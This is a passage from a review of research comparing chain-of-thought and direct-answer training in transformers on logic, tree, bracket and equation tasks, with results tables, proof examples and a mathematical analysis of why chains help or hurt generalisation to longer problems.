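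The same thing happened on their second task, which asks about routes through a branching tree of 16 numbered nodes. Direct-answer models reached 80 to 90 per cent accuracy when asked whether a given node could be reached from the root. The program that generated the trees, taken from an earlier study, added nodes in numerical order, so away from the main route a child's number was always higher than its parent's. When the researchers removed this pattern, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent.

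Both cases are reasons to be cautious about any direct-answer model that does well on new problems, because test problems generated by the same program as the training problems contain the same accidental cues. A model that writes its reasoning first can also pick up cues, but it still has to write the correct steps, which are much harder to get right by counting letters.

The tree task also suggests that a chain can help without breaking the problem into easy steps. In the chain version, the model writes the route from the root down to the target. The first move is the hardest, because the root may have two branches and the model can't tell which to take without working out the whole route. Yet a six-layer model trained on 150,000 routes reached 99.9 per cent. Maltoni and Ferrara think the written route acts as a curriculum, in which the model first learns the last moves, which are close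 to the target and easy to predict, then works up to earlier moves and longer routes.

A two-layer model trained on the same routes reached only 54 per cent, because it had too few layers to work out the route before writing. When the researchers had it write the route from the target up to the root, where each node has only one parent, it reached 99.7 per cent after two passes through the data.

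### Bracket puzzles

Valle and Reid tested models on problems outside the range of their training data. Their problems are strings of correctly nested brackets, which they treat as trees. A pair of brackets inside another pair is its child, and a pair with nothing inside is a leaf. In the *deepest path* task, the model has to write the opening brackets on the way to the most deeply nested leaf. The chain removes the shallowest remaining leaf at each step until only that path is left:

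```
problem    (([{}()]){()[][]})
step 1     (([{}()]){[][]})
step 2     (([{}()]){[]})
step 3     (([{}()]){})
step 4     (([{}()]))
step 5     (([()]))
answer     (([(
```

The other task is to find the largest group of siblings that are all leaves. In this example, that group is the three pairs inside the second set of curly brackets. The chain for this task also prunes the tree, but in far fewer steps.

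Valle and Reid first trained direct-answer models on strings of 32 pairs with a depth of exactly 16. The models found the deepest path in 99.8 per cent of new strings with the same length and depth, but in 34.9 per cent when only the length changed and in none when only the depth changed.

For the main comparison, the researchers fixed the length at 32 pairs and varied the structure, which is the depth in the first task and the size of the largest leaf group in the second. They trained the models on some structures and tested them on the ones they left out, which were random values, two blocks of values, every other value, the middle of the range, the high end or the low end. The models had four layers and about a million parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the left-out structures. "Dots" refers to models whose training chains had a dot in place of every token.

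| Left out of training | Path: direct | Path: chain | Path: dots | Group: direct | Group: chain | Group: dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.6 | 95.4 | 9.8 | 91.7 | 97.8 | 30.3 |
| Blocks | 94.6 | 98.7 | 5.4 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 44.5 |
| Every other | 98.5 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 88.4 | 97.7 | 36.4 |
| Middle | 80.5 | 98.0 | 4.3 | 85.8 | 97.1 | 29.1 |
| High end | 50.9 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
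| Low end | 39.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 11.3 |

Chains helped most when the gap in the training data was wide and made little difference when it was narrow. The advantage usually grew when a single model learned both tasks. For example, when every other depth was missing from the training data, the direct-answer model fell to 62.7 per cent on the deepest path, while the chain-first model stayed at 98.6 per cent.

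The low end is the exception, with direct answers scoring 39.6 and chains 21.6, and it is the most informative row for a comparison with 2020. Each step of a deepest-path chain removes one pair, so a string of 32 pairs with depth d takes 32 − d steps, which is 12 at depth 20 and 22 at depth 10. Shallow problems therefore need longer chains, and a model trained without shallow problems has to write more steps to solve them than it ever wrote in training. At the high end, where the chains are shorter than in training, chains scored higher than direct answers.

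The dots test addresses another possible explanation, that chains help only because extra tokens give a model more computation, whatever they contain. Valle and Reid cite earlier work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless tokens improved performance. Here the dots made performance collapse, so the chain's content must matter. However, the models with dots also did far worse than the models with no chain, so the dots themselves were a handicap. A model trained with dots has to produce a long run of identical symbols and then answer at a position that varies from problem to problem. The gap between chains and dots therefore exaggerates the value of the content, and the gap between chains and direct answers is a fairer guide.

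When a chain-first model was tested beyond its training range, its right answers often came with invalid chains. In the low-end test on the deepest path, about 60 per cent of its correct answers followed an invalid chain, compared with about 6 per cent in the test with random gaps. As with the heights, this doesn't prove that the model ignored its chain, because removing the wrong leaf makes the chain invalid but doesn't make the answer wrong if that leaf isn't on the deepest path.

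### Why chains won here but not in 2020

The answer depends partly on what "harder" means. Neither Pengmei and colleagues nor Maltoni and Ferrara required a model to write a longer chain of reasoning than those it was trained on. Takanami and Pehlevan point out that models in practice may have to do this, and that performance can get worse as the reasoning gets longer. The kinship puzzles above level 6 and the shallow bracket problems both require longer chains, and models that answered directly did better on both.

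But the kinship models that wrote short proofs also did poorly at levels 3 and 5, where the proofs were no longer than in training. Their chains were harder to write. A step in the five-implication task copies a given rule, and a step in the comparison task is a single number. A kinship step derives a new fact, so the model has to choose which two facts to combine and know the rule that combines them. Even if each step were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a nine-step proof would be right only 63 per cent of the time.

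Where the model gets the facts also matters. When they are in its weights, as in the composition task, writing out the reasoning puts them in the text, where the model can reuse them. The kinship stories already state all the facts, so written reasoning has less to add. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the five-implication problems also state all their facts, and direct-answer training failed on them completely.

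The form of the answer may account for that failure. A direct-answer model in the five-implication task learns from a single yes or no, whereas a kinship model learns from one of 20 relationships, which rules out many more wrong methods. In the deepest-path task, the direct answer is a whole path, written one bracket at a time, so it already works a little like a chain of reasoning. Direct answers did much better on these two tasks than on the five implications. None of the experiments varied the form of the answer on its own, so this explanation is a guess.

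The training aids that Valle and Reid used provide the clearest link to the 2020 result. Both kinds of model were trained with SkipAlign, which leaves gaps in the position numbers so that training covers positions that would otherwise occur only in longer texts. The other aid, *step dropout*, deletes each step of a training chain with a probability of 15 per cent, so the model can't rely on a chain of fixed length. Only the chain-first models could use step dropout, since direct answers have no steps to delete.

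Without either aid, direct answers scored higher than chains on the deepest path in five of the six tests. With random depths missing, direct answers scored 88.9 per cent and chains 59.8. Adding step dropout alone raised the chain-first score in that test to 94.4 per cent, and chains then scored higher in five of the six tests. On the leaf-group task, whose chains are much shorter, chains scored higher in five of the six tests even without the aids. These results support Gontier and colleagues' suspicion that their models handled unfamiliar positions badly. When chains are long and a small model has no help with positions, it can do better by answering directly, even on a task where a well-trained chain would score higher.

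## Pretrained models fine-tuned on propositional proofs

Tong and colleagues took models already trained on large amounts of text and code and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on a narrow task. Chain-first training gave better answers on two families of logical statements, while direct-answer training gave better answers on two others. The researchers link this difference to the type of task, as chains helped when the problems were varied and had fairly short proofs, but hurt when the problems were much alike and had long proofs. The pattern appeared in three families of models, but the two tasks that favoured direct answers have other unusual features that could explain much of the result.

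### The PITA data set

PITA contains over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines letters using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). The model has to say whether a statement is true, which here means true whichever of its letters are true. For example, p → (p ∨ q) is true, but p → q is false because p could be true while q is false.

The chains come from a program that searches for a proof and records every attempt, including those that fail. Put into words instead of Lean code, the chain for a very small statement would look like this:

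```
state 0   prove p → (q ∨ p)
          assume p
state 1   given p, prove q ∨ p
          try the left side
state 2   given p, prove q
          stuck: go back to state 1
          try the right side
state 3   given p, prove p
          use the given fact
state 4   complete
verdict   true
```

The search tries its options in a fixed order, so a given statement always produces the same chain. If every option fails, the verdict is "false", although this shows only that the search found no proof. Tong and colleagues set this distinction aside. They included the failed attempts partly because earlier work had found that such attempts make a model better at proving theorems. Depth is the highest state number, which is 4 here.

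The statements form four groups, or *splits*:

| Split | Example | Verdict | Statements | Tokens per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | p → (p ∨ q) | true | 3.6 million | 390 |
| Imply | p → (q → p) | true | 11 million | 1,050 |
| Or | p → (q ∨ r ∨ s ∨ t) | false | 8.7 million | 9,000 |
| Pigeonhole | ((a1 ∨ a3) ∧ b3) → ((a2 ∧ b2) ∨ (a3 ∧ b3)) | false | 51,000 | 20,000 |

The last column divides each split's total tokens by its number of statements, so the averages include the proofs. Chains get long quickly because every state repeats the known facts and the remaining goal.

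Full contains every statement with up to five basic parts. Imply allows only the arrow (→) but can still express anything in Full. For example, p ∨ q becomes (p → ⊥) → q, where ⊥ is always false. An Or statement is true if the letter on the left also appears in the list on the right.

The pigeonhole principle says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. In the example, a1 means that pigeon a is in hole 1. The statement is that if a is in hole 1 or 3 and b is in hole 3, then they share hole 2 or hole 3. This is false, because a could be in hole 1. Proofs of such statements can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes, so logicians often use the statements to test automated provers.

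The Full and Imply splits are broad and mostly shallow, while Or and Pigeonhole are narrow, and Pigeonhole is by far the deepest. Tong and colleagues compare the first pair to a boule, a round loaf, and the second to a baguette. Breadth ignores the choice of letters, the order of alternatives and the placing of brackets, so Or has only two distinct statements for each list length, one true and one false. All 51,000 Pigeonhole statements come from 36 sets of conditions, with the brackets arranged in every possible way.

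### Results on longer proofs

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, separating training from test examples at the median proof length of each split. They trained on about 80,000 examples, by which point accuracy had usually levelled off. They used QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones.

Both kinds of model did well on new statements with proofs of the training length, so the difficulty lay in the longer proofs. The table shows average results on the longer proofs, in percent, for the largest Qwen models, which had 32 billion parameters, or 7 billion for Pigeonhole because of the compute required.

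| Split | Direct: accuracy | Chain: accuracy | Chain: no verdict | Direct: balanced accuracy | Chain: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 | 79.7 | 87.9–88.9 |
| Imply | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 | 59.1 | 66.6–69.6 |
| Or | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 96.2–97.1 |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 | 90.5 | 33.8–59.4 |

Fine-tuning on chains led to higher scores on both broad splits and lower scores on both narrow ones. Tong and colleagues put the Pigeonhole gap at up to 50 percentage points, and the averages here differ by 47. The gap on Or is only 3.4 points, so the evidence against chains on deep problems comes mainly from Pigeonhole.

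The results also varied a good deal between training runs, with a standard deviation in chain-first accuracy of 25 points on Imply and about 20 on Pigeonhole. The advantage of chains on the broad splits was clearest in the larger models, and Tong and colleagues caution that the ranking may not hold at every size.

### The changing mix of true and false

Splitting the data by proof length also changed the proportion of true statements. On Imply, 99.0 per cent of the training statements were true, compared with 14.3 per cent of the test statements. This is probably because false statements tend to have longer chains, since a search can stop as soon as it finds a proof but otherwise has to try every option.

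A direct-answer model can do very well on the Imply training data by always answering "true". The trained direct-answer models called 73 per cent of the false test statements true. The chain-first models made this mistake on about 20 per cent of the false statements for which they gave a verdict.

The shift makes raw accuracy hard to interpret on Pigeonhole too. Its test statements were true 13.2 per cent of the time, so always answering "false" would score 86.8 per cent, slightly more than the direct-answer model.

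*Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 50 per cent, whatever the mix. Chains without a verdict complicate the calculation, because the saved results recorded how many there were but not how many belonged to true statements. Tong and colleagues therefore calculated a range:

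```
balanced accuracy = ½ × [ T / (T + t + u)  +  F / (F + f + U − u) ]
```

T and F are the numbers of true and false statements that the model classified correctly, and t and f are the numbers it classified wrongly. U is the number of chains without a verdict, and u is the unknown number of those that belonged to true statements. Trying every value of u from 0 to U gives the lowest and highest possible scores.

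The ranking on all four splits is the same for every value of u, but the sizes of the gaps change. On Imply, the advantage of chains falls from 42 points to between 7 and 11. Most of the raw gap therefore reflects how strongly each model had learned to answer "true". That bias is a real weakness of direct-answer training, but it is different from an inability to handle longer proofs. On Pigeonhole, the direct-answer model correctly identified every true statement and 81 per cent of the false ones, so it was doing much more than guessing the more common answer.

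### Chains that never finish

Every model had a limit of 32,000 tokens, and a chain that reached it without a verdict counted as wrong. The chain-first model ran out of tokens on 49.4 per cent of the Pigeonhole problems and got 63.4 per cent wrong in total, so unfinished chains account for 78 per cent of its errors there. On Or, they account for nearly all of its errors.

The remaining errors, where a model gives the wrong verdict, are harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues say that chains generally reduced them. On Pigeonhole, the chain-first model gave a wrong verdict on 14.0 per cent of all problems and the direct-answer model on 16.6 per cent. But the chain-first model reached a verdict on only about half of the problems, and 28 per cent of those verdicts were wrong, so running out of space only partly explains its low accuracy.

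In one Pigeonhole chain that didn't finish, the model reproduced the correct proof for several thousand tokens, then numbered a state 100 instead of 59. After that it followed a different path and was still writing when it reached the limit. State numbers have no logical meaning, but the chain uses them to mark where to return after a failed attempt, so a numbering mistake can disrupt the rest of the search.

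A higher limit might not have helped that chain, because the correct proof ended well within 32,000 tokens. It might help others, because some correct chains may come close to the limit. The average Pigeonhole example is about 20,000 tokens long, and the test problems have longer proofs than the training problems.

More computation may not be enough for models to solve longer problems. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* reports that models finding the shortest path through a map transferred well to unfamiliar maps but consistently failed on longer problems, which it attributes to "recursive instability". Extra computation at test time improved performance but did not fix this failure.

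### Checking the chains in Lean

Tong and colleagues used Lean to check whether the chains were valid on 100 test problems from each split. They used one 7-billion-parameter chain-first model per split. A chain passed their strictest test if the verdict was right and, even in branches the model later abandoned, Lean accepted every step and every state matched the one Lean computed.

| Split | Right verdicts (of 100) | Right verdicts with a chain that passed | Valid proofs among "true" verdicts |
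|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 72 | 19 of 29 |
| Imply | 59 | 23 | 1 of 37 |
| Or | 95 | 86 | 32 of 32 |
| Pigeonhole | 48 | 30 | 0 of 15 |

On Imply, most of the correct verdicts followed a faulty chain. This matters for the claim that chains help on broad tasks, because the better verdicts there did not usually come with better proofs. The model may have reached some verdicts partly without relying on the steps it wrote. A faulty search can also end in "false" and be right by luck, since most of the longer Imply statements are false.

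The last column uses a looser test that checks only whether the steps the model finally kept prove the statement. Even so, none of the 15 Pigeonhole statements that the model labelled true had a valid proof. On average, though, the first error in a Pigeonhole chain came after 82 per cent of the steps.

In one failed example from Full, a single error led to the wrong answer. The statement was ((⊤ ∨ p) ∧ (q → q)) → r, where ⊤ stands for something always true. It is false, because the facts on the left always hold, whether or not r does. The model separated these facts correctly but then treated "⊤ ∨ p" as a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so it declared r proved and answered "true". The faulty step was well formed, so a reader checking only whether the text looked like a proof would have missed it.

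### Does depth explain the reversal?

Proofs might help on the broad splits only because they give the model more text to learn from. To test this, Tong and colleagues made two copies of a model already trained on proofs, then trained one further on verdicts alone and the other on chains, with roughly the same number of target tokens.

The reversal remained, with the chain-first copy ahead of the direct-answer copy in median accuracy on Full (82 per cent to 69) and Imply (57 to 30), but behind on Or (96.5 to 100). The earlier training on proofs was therefore not enough for the direct-answer copy to close the gap on the broad splits. The direct-answer copy also led on Pigeonhole, by 48 to 2, but that result came from a much smaller model with half a billion parameters. There were only four direct-answer runs, and the middle half of their scores ranged from 16 to 79.5.

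This control doesn't show that depth causes chains to do worse on the narrow splits. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effects of depth and breadth from those of syntax, vocabulary, text length and the behaviour of the proof search.

Chains in the Or split are long because the proof search takes a list apart piece by piece, though the question is only whether a name appears in the list. A transformer can look for a matching name among all the earlier tokens at once. In one test problem, the chain-first model correctly wrote 23 steps and several thousand tokens to establish that a list contained p88. That problem is deep by PITA's measure only because of the method of proof. A chain that just named the matching item would be almost as short as a direct answer.

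Pigeonhole is a better test of depth because a quick look won't reveal the answer, but all its statements come from 36 sets of conditions. Rearranging brackets within a series of "ands" or "ors" can change the length of the search but not whether the statement is true. If arrangements of the same conditions fell on both sides of the cutoff, a direct-answer model could repeat the verdict it learned for those conditions in training, while the chain-first model would still have to write out a new, longer search. Some of the direct-answer model's success may therefore come from having seen the conditions before rather than from an ability to solve deeper problems.

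All the chains also follow one style of proof, which records a fixed search with its dead ends. A different layout might be easier to continue in longer proofs. The researchers point out that their models learned from supplied proofs, unlike models trained by reward to develop their own chains of thought. Like the 2020 results with kinship models, these results show that direct answers can beat this kind of chain on long problems, but they don't show that every kind of chain would lose.

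### A simpler task with a mathematical explanation

PITA's splits differ in too many ways for an exact analysis, so Tong and colleagues also studied *transitive inference*, the kind of reasoning the A→D problem requires. Their version has B separate branches, each a line of D symbols. The model receives two symbols and predicts whether the first leads to the second. D represents depth and B represents breadth.

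Before giving its verdict, the chain-first model lists the rest of the second symbol's branch. With four symbols in each branch, the training text might look like this:

```
direct-answer:   A1 A4                 yes
chain-first:     A1 A4 | A1 A2 A3      yes
chain-first:     B1 A4 | A1 A2 A3      no
```

The two symbols are at most k places apart in training and farther apart in the test. In the "no" examples, the symbols always come from different branches, so the model only needs to determine whether two symbols share a branch and never has to detect that A4→A1 is backwards.

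The models were transformers with one layer and no information about the positions of symbols. Their *width*, H, is the number of values that represent each symbol. The experiments gave these relationships:

| | Direct-answer | Chain-first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on distant pairs as breadth grows | falls as B⁻² | stays level |
| Greatest depth the model can learn | grows with H | grows with √H |
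| Greatest breadth the model can learn | grows with H² | grows with H² |

A model four times as wide can therefore learn tasks four times as deep when trained on direct answers, but only twice as deep when trained on chains. The learnable breadth grows sixteenfold in both cases.

The direct-answer model fails on broad tasks because it learns to answer "no" too often. Each symbol appears in "no" examples with symbols from all the other branches, and each of these examples lowers the model's score for any pair containing that symbol. Training on nearby "yes" pairs raises their scores again, but distant "yes" pairs are not in the training data, so their scores stay low. When Tong and colleagues trained 100 models on 50 branches of ten symbols, with training pairs up to five places apart, the models wrongly rejected nearly all the "yes" pairs that were farther apart.

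The rate of decline comes from a rough estimate. Suppose a distant "yes" pair has an average score of s − β, where s is the score the pair would have with only two branches and β is the total downward push from the "no" examples. The model answers "yes" if the score is above zero. If scores vary around their average with variance σ², and β is larger than s, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality gives:

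```
chance of answering "yes"  ≤  σ² / (σ² + (β − s)²)
```

If β grows in proportion to B while σ² stays fixed, the right-hand side eventually falls as 1/B², so doubling the number of branches then cuts the limit to about a quarter. Tong and colleagues only conjecture that β grows this way, but the measured decline was close to the predicted rate, especially for widely separated pairs.

The chain-first model avoids the problem because its text always contains the whole branch. For the distant pair A1 and A4, the text before the verdict contains A1 twice and A2, A3 and A4 once each. For the nearby pair A1 and A2, it contains the same symbols in a different order. A model that ignores order can't tell these texts apart, so if it answers the nearby pair correctly, it also answers the distant one correctly. When the researchers let the list stop as soon as it reached the first symbol, generalisation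 became much worse, as this explanation predicts.

### Where the square root comes from

Tong and colleagues found that their trained model attended almost equally to every symbol, so in effect it averaged the whole text before giving its verdict. To analyse this, they represented each symbol by H random values with mean 0 and variance 1. Let L be the number of symbols before the verdict, roughly the length of the chain.

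If the answer is "no", the text contains L different symbols. If the answer is "yes", one symbol appears twice and the other L − 2 appear once. Doubling a value multiplies its variance by four, so each value in the average has this variance:

```
"no":    L / L²            =  1 / L
"yes":   (4 + L − 2) / L²  =  (L + 2) / L²
```

The ratio of the two variances is 1 + 2/L, so the only sign of a "yes" is a slightly more spread-out average, and it gets weaker as the text gets longer. A wider model has more values from which to detect this sign.

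The next step is to measure how different the two distributions are. One such measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), can be calculated exactly for normal distributions:

```
KL  =  (H/2) × [ L/(L + 2) − 1 + ln((L + 2)/L) ]  ≤  H / L²
```

With u = 2/L, the expression in square brackets is 1/(1 + u) − 1 + ln(1 + u), which is at most u²/2, or 2/L². Multiplying this by H/2 gives the simpler bound on the right, H/L².

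A result called Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When "yes" and "no" are equally common, the best possible accuracy is half of 1 + TV:

```
TV             ≤  √(KL/2)  ≤  √H / (√2 × L)
best accuracy  =  ½ × (1 + TV)  ≤  ½ + √H / (2√2 × L)
```

For H = 1,024, √H is 32. At a chain length L of 32, TV is at most 0.71 and accuracy at most 85 per cent. At a length of 320, TV is at most 0.071 and accuracy at most 54 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. Raising the accuracy limit at 320 to 85 per cent would require a model 100 times as wide. The limit falls if L grows faster than √H, and L grows with depth because the chain lists a whole branch.

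The direct-answer model always averages two symbols, so depth doesn't dilute its text in this way. It is limited by having to store which symbols belong together. The symbols' random values interfere with one another, and the interference becomes too strong once the number of symbols on a branch outgrows H.

### How far the simple model applies

The calculation assumes the model has a correct chain, so any mistakes in writing one would reduce performance further. It also assumes fresh random values for every example, whereas the trained model's symbols keep the same values throughout, so it could learn which symbols go together and do better than the formula allows. Tong and colleagues think the formula still works when there are many symbols and few repeated examples, and it matches the measured growth with √H.

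The comparison with PITA is looser. In the simple task, every chain lists a whole branch, so the test chains are never longer than the training chains. The √H limit concerns how well the model can learn the training problems. The models fine-tuned on PITA learned their training problems well but failed when they had to write longer chains, which the simple model never has to do. Tong and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ and present the task as a separate example of the same trade-off.

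The √H limit also depends on averaging. A transformer with more layers could compare symbols directly, with one layer checking whether each symbol had appeared earlier and a later layer passing on the result. A repeated symbol might then be nearly as easy to find among 320 symbols as among 32. The models fine-tuned on PITA have many layers and can attend selectively, so the limit need not apply to them. The derailed Pigeonhole proof also points to a different problem, because the model went wrong while writing the chain, before there was a complete chain to average.

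## Experiments that change the chain

Tong and colleagues wrote all their chains in one style, but other researchers have kept the problem fixed and changed the chain. They have varied how the model produces it, which steps it contains, whether its contents are true, and how many training examples include one. The 2020 comparison of four proof formats was an early example, but some later changes had much larger effects.

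### One pass or one step at a time

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) provide a useful direct-answer baseline in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on facts and rules in simple English. For example, the facts might be that Charlie is blue and big, and the rules that blue people are kind, kind people are young, and big, young people are quiet. The model has to say whether "Charlie is quiet" is true, which takes three steps to derive. Any statement that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false.

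On this task, a single extra step in the training questions determined whether direct-answer training generalised very well or very badly. A model trained on questions of up to three steps got 98.8 per cent of four-step questions and 97.6 per cent of five-step questions right. A model trained on questions of up to two steps got 71.1 per cent right at three steps, 43.4 at four and 37.2 at five. The last two scores are below the roughly 50 per cent that guessing would give, so this model was making a systematic error. It probably treated a fact as false whenever the proof was longer than it could follow, which gives the wrong answer both to that fact and to its negation.

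Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained models to write proofs for the same kind of problem. They started from the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, another pretrained transformer. Their *one-pass* model writes the answer and then the whole proof. Their *iterative* model writes only one new fact at a time, along with its support. A program adds this fact to the problem and runs the model again, until the model replies that nothing more follows. The program then looks for the statement in question among the derived facts. For Charlie, the two outputs look roughly like this:

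```
one pass    true; rule 3 (big, rule 2 (rule 1 (blue)))

iterative   run 1   Charlie is kind     from "blue" and rule 1
            run 2   Charlie is young    from "kind" and rule 2
            run 3   Charlie is quiet    from "big", "young" and rule 3
            run 4   nothing more follows
```

The one-pass proof also spells out the intermediate facts, but only after this outline. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and proofs for models trained on questions of up to three steps.

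| Steps | Direct-answer model | One pass: answers | Iterative: answers | One pass: proofs | Iterative: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

The one-pass model wrote slightly better proofs than the iterative model at three steps, but its proofs got much worse at five, while the iterative model's barely did. Each run of the iterative model solves a one-step problem like the ones in training, so a deeper question needs more runs but not a longer output. Errors can build up over the runs, but Tafjord and colleagues found single steps reliable enough to keep this small.

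The test was less new to the iterative model than the table suggests. The training questions needed at most three steps, but some of the training problems had consequences up to seven steps deep, and the iterative model was trained to derive all the consequences of each problem.

The direct-answer model did nearly as well as the iterative one and much better than the one-pass model at five steps. The comparison is loose because the direct-answer model started from a different pretrained model and used an earlier version of the data. Its results also include statements with no proof, which Tafjord and colleagues count separately. Even so, direct answers left little room for improvement on this task, so the iterative model's high scores are weak evidence that chains were necessary.

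The one-pass model writes its answer before its proof, like the models that wrote reversed proofs in 2020, so its wrong answers can't result from following a bad proof. In a second version of the task, where "unknown" was also a possible answer, it answered 93.7 per cent of the five-step questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 35.1 per cent. Tafjord and colleagues also had it check its own proofs by answering a separate question about each step. On the original version, it confirmed only about half of its correct five-step proofs.

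The iterative method's advantage also held on handwritten rules about birds and electric circuits. The iterative model got 97.0 per cent of these answers right and the one-pass model 85.5, even though the one-pass model had trained on proofs of up to five steps. The drawback is that the iterative model derives every fact it can, whether or not the question needs it, and each new fact makes the input longer.

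### Which steps to write

Unlike the one-pass model, the iterative model works one step at a time and derives facts that the answer doesn't need. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2023) varied these two features separately in *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies*. Each of their problems gives a short list of equations, such as D=A+2, A=1, B=A+1, C=3+B, and asks for the value of one variable, such as C. Depth is the number of equations needed, which is three here because C doesn't depend on D. They trained T5 models on 5,000 problems with depths of one to five and tested them on depths of up to 12.

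The *output strategy* is how much the model writes before the text goes back in as input:

- *All-at-once*: the model writes the whole chain and the answer in one go.
- *Step-by-step*: the model writes one step, which is added to the input for the next run.
- *Token-by-token*: the same, but with a single token per run.

The *chaining strategy* is the choice of steps. In simplified form, the three versions for the problem above are:

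```
shortest      A=1, B=2, C=5
exhaustive    A=1, D=3, B=2, C=5
backward      C=3+B, B=A+1, A=1, B=2, C=5
```

Aoki and colleagues compared the three output strategies using the shortest chain. All three gave better answers than a model trained to answer directly. Step-by-step was the best of the three, followed by token-by-token and then all-at-once, which suggests that dividing the work into whole steps helps. On problems of depth 12, the all-at-once model wrote chains that were too short, and the authors suspect that it had learned the usual length of a training chain.

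They then compared the chaining strategies using step-by-step output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Depth | Shortest | Exhaustive | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 99.8 | 100 |
| 12 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The longer chains did better, and the chains were correct almost exactly as often as the answers. To write the shortest chain, a model has to work out which equations matter before it writes anything. It needs no plan for an exhaustive chain, because it solves the leftmost equation it can. For a backward chain, it writes the plan out, tracing from C to B to A before solving anything. Of 32 wrong answers examined from the shortest-chain model at depth 12, just over half came from miscopying an equation. In others, the model skipped the copying and assigned a value at random. These mistakes were rare with the other two chains.

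The extra steps helped only in combination with step-by-step output. Exhaustive and backward chains were ineffective when the model wrote everything in one go.

The backward chain starts from the goal by copying the equation for C, which the problem already states. It gives the answer last, so the model can use the written steps to reach it, whereas the reversed proofs of 2020 gave the answer first.

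Aoki and colleagues present their results as a reply to Gontier and colleagues, arguing that a suitable output strategy removes the disadvantage of chains on long problems. They show this for equations, where each step is a copy followed by an addition. A kinship step also requires choosing the right rule for combining two relationships. Aoki and colleagues say their findings may not extend to more complex reasoning or natural language. The step-by-step method changes the system as well as the chain, because the model starts each step afresh and never has to produce a long output.

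### Leaving steps out

Developers often have to decide how detailed a chain should be, since detailed solutions are expensive to write. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, tested this by deleting steps at random from the training chains. They used three kinds of problem:

- *Longest increasing subsequence* asks for the length of the longest rising series in a list of numbers, skipping numbers where necessary. In 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 it is three (for example, 1, 4, 5).
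- *Path counting* asks how many ways there are to reach the end of a track in moves of one, two or three squares when some squares are forbidden.
- *Equation restoration* gives the values of several variables, from which the model has to recover the equations linking them and then calculate new values.

Each step of a full chain lists the earlier results it depends on, the new result and the running total.

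In two of these tasks, the "harder" test problems are a size the models had not seen in training, but smaller than the largest training problems. The subsequence models trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and were tested on lists of 10, while the path models trained on tracks of 20 and 40 squares and were tested on 30. These tests correspond to levels 3 and 5 in the kinship experiment rather than levels 7 to 10. In equation restoration, the numbers of variables and equations change between training and test.

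The table shows the percentage of correct results on problems like those in training and on the changed problems. The last two rows are two versions of the same task.

| Task | Direct: familiar | Direct: changed | Full chain: familiar | Full chain: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsequence | 97 | 14 | 99.5 | 75 |
| Path counting | 83 | 21 | 100 | 81 |
| Equations, version 1 | 39 | 2 | 100 | 95.9 |
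| Equations, version 2 | 49 | 12.6 | 95 | 90.5 |

The scoring was stricter for chains because it also counted intermediate results, so the table, if anything, understates their advantage. More data helped the direct-answer models little. Even with 10 million training examples, they reached only about 30 per cent on the changed problems in the first two tasks. Models with full chains scored between 55 and 75 per cent on the same problems with only 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Wang and colleagues report that chains reduce the data needed by up to 80 per cent, but this figure counts examples, and an example with a chain contains much more text.

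The direct-answer failure is surprising because the no-proof kinship model in 2020 did well at sizes between those in training. The spacing of the training sizes may matter. The kinship model's training levels, 2, 4 and 6, were close together, but a model trained only on lists of four and 16 could learn a separate method for each length, neither of which works for ten.

The effect of training on incomplete chains depended on how many steps were missing. Models trained on chains that kept about 70 per cent of their steps did well on the changed problems, but those whose chains kept 30 to 50 per cent did badly. Valle and Reid found that deleting 15 per cent of the steps helped their bracket models. The two findings are compatible if occasional gaps stop the model from relying on a fixed length, while frequent gaps force it to do several steps at once without writing them.

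Removing repeated information from the question in the equation chains also reduced accuracy on the changed problems, from 94.7 to 12.6 per cent in one version and from 95.2 to 55.8 per cent in the other. The models trained without repetitions had also learned the training problems poorly, at 43.6 and 63.8 per cent, so the repetitions helped models learn the task itself. Repeating a fact places it close to where the model needs it, even though it adds no new information. Wang and colleagues argue that attention to distant tokens can become too weak to be useful.

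### Mixing chains with direct answers

A training set can mix chains with direct answers, as Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025) did in *To Think or Not to Think*. Each training text contains 40 solved examples of one made-up rule, and every text has a new rule. The model has to work out the rule from the examples, so it is trained to learn from a prompt rather than to do a single task. Each example has four input symbols and an answer, and may also show the three intermediate symbols that lead to the answer.

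The share of examples with chains varied between texts according to a formula:

```
share in text j  =  (j / T)^α
average share    ≈  1 / (α + 1)
```

T is the number of texts, which the researchers shuffled before training. Every example includes a chain when α is 0, and none does when α is infinite. At α = 2, about a third of the examples include a chain.

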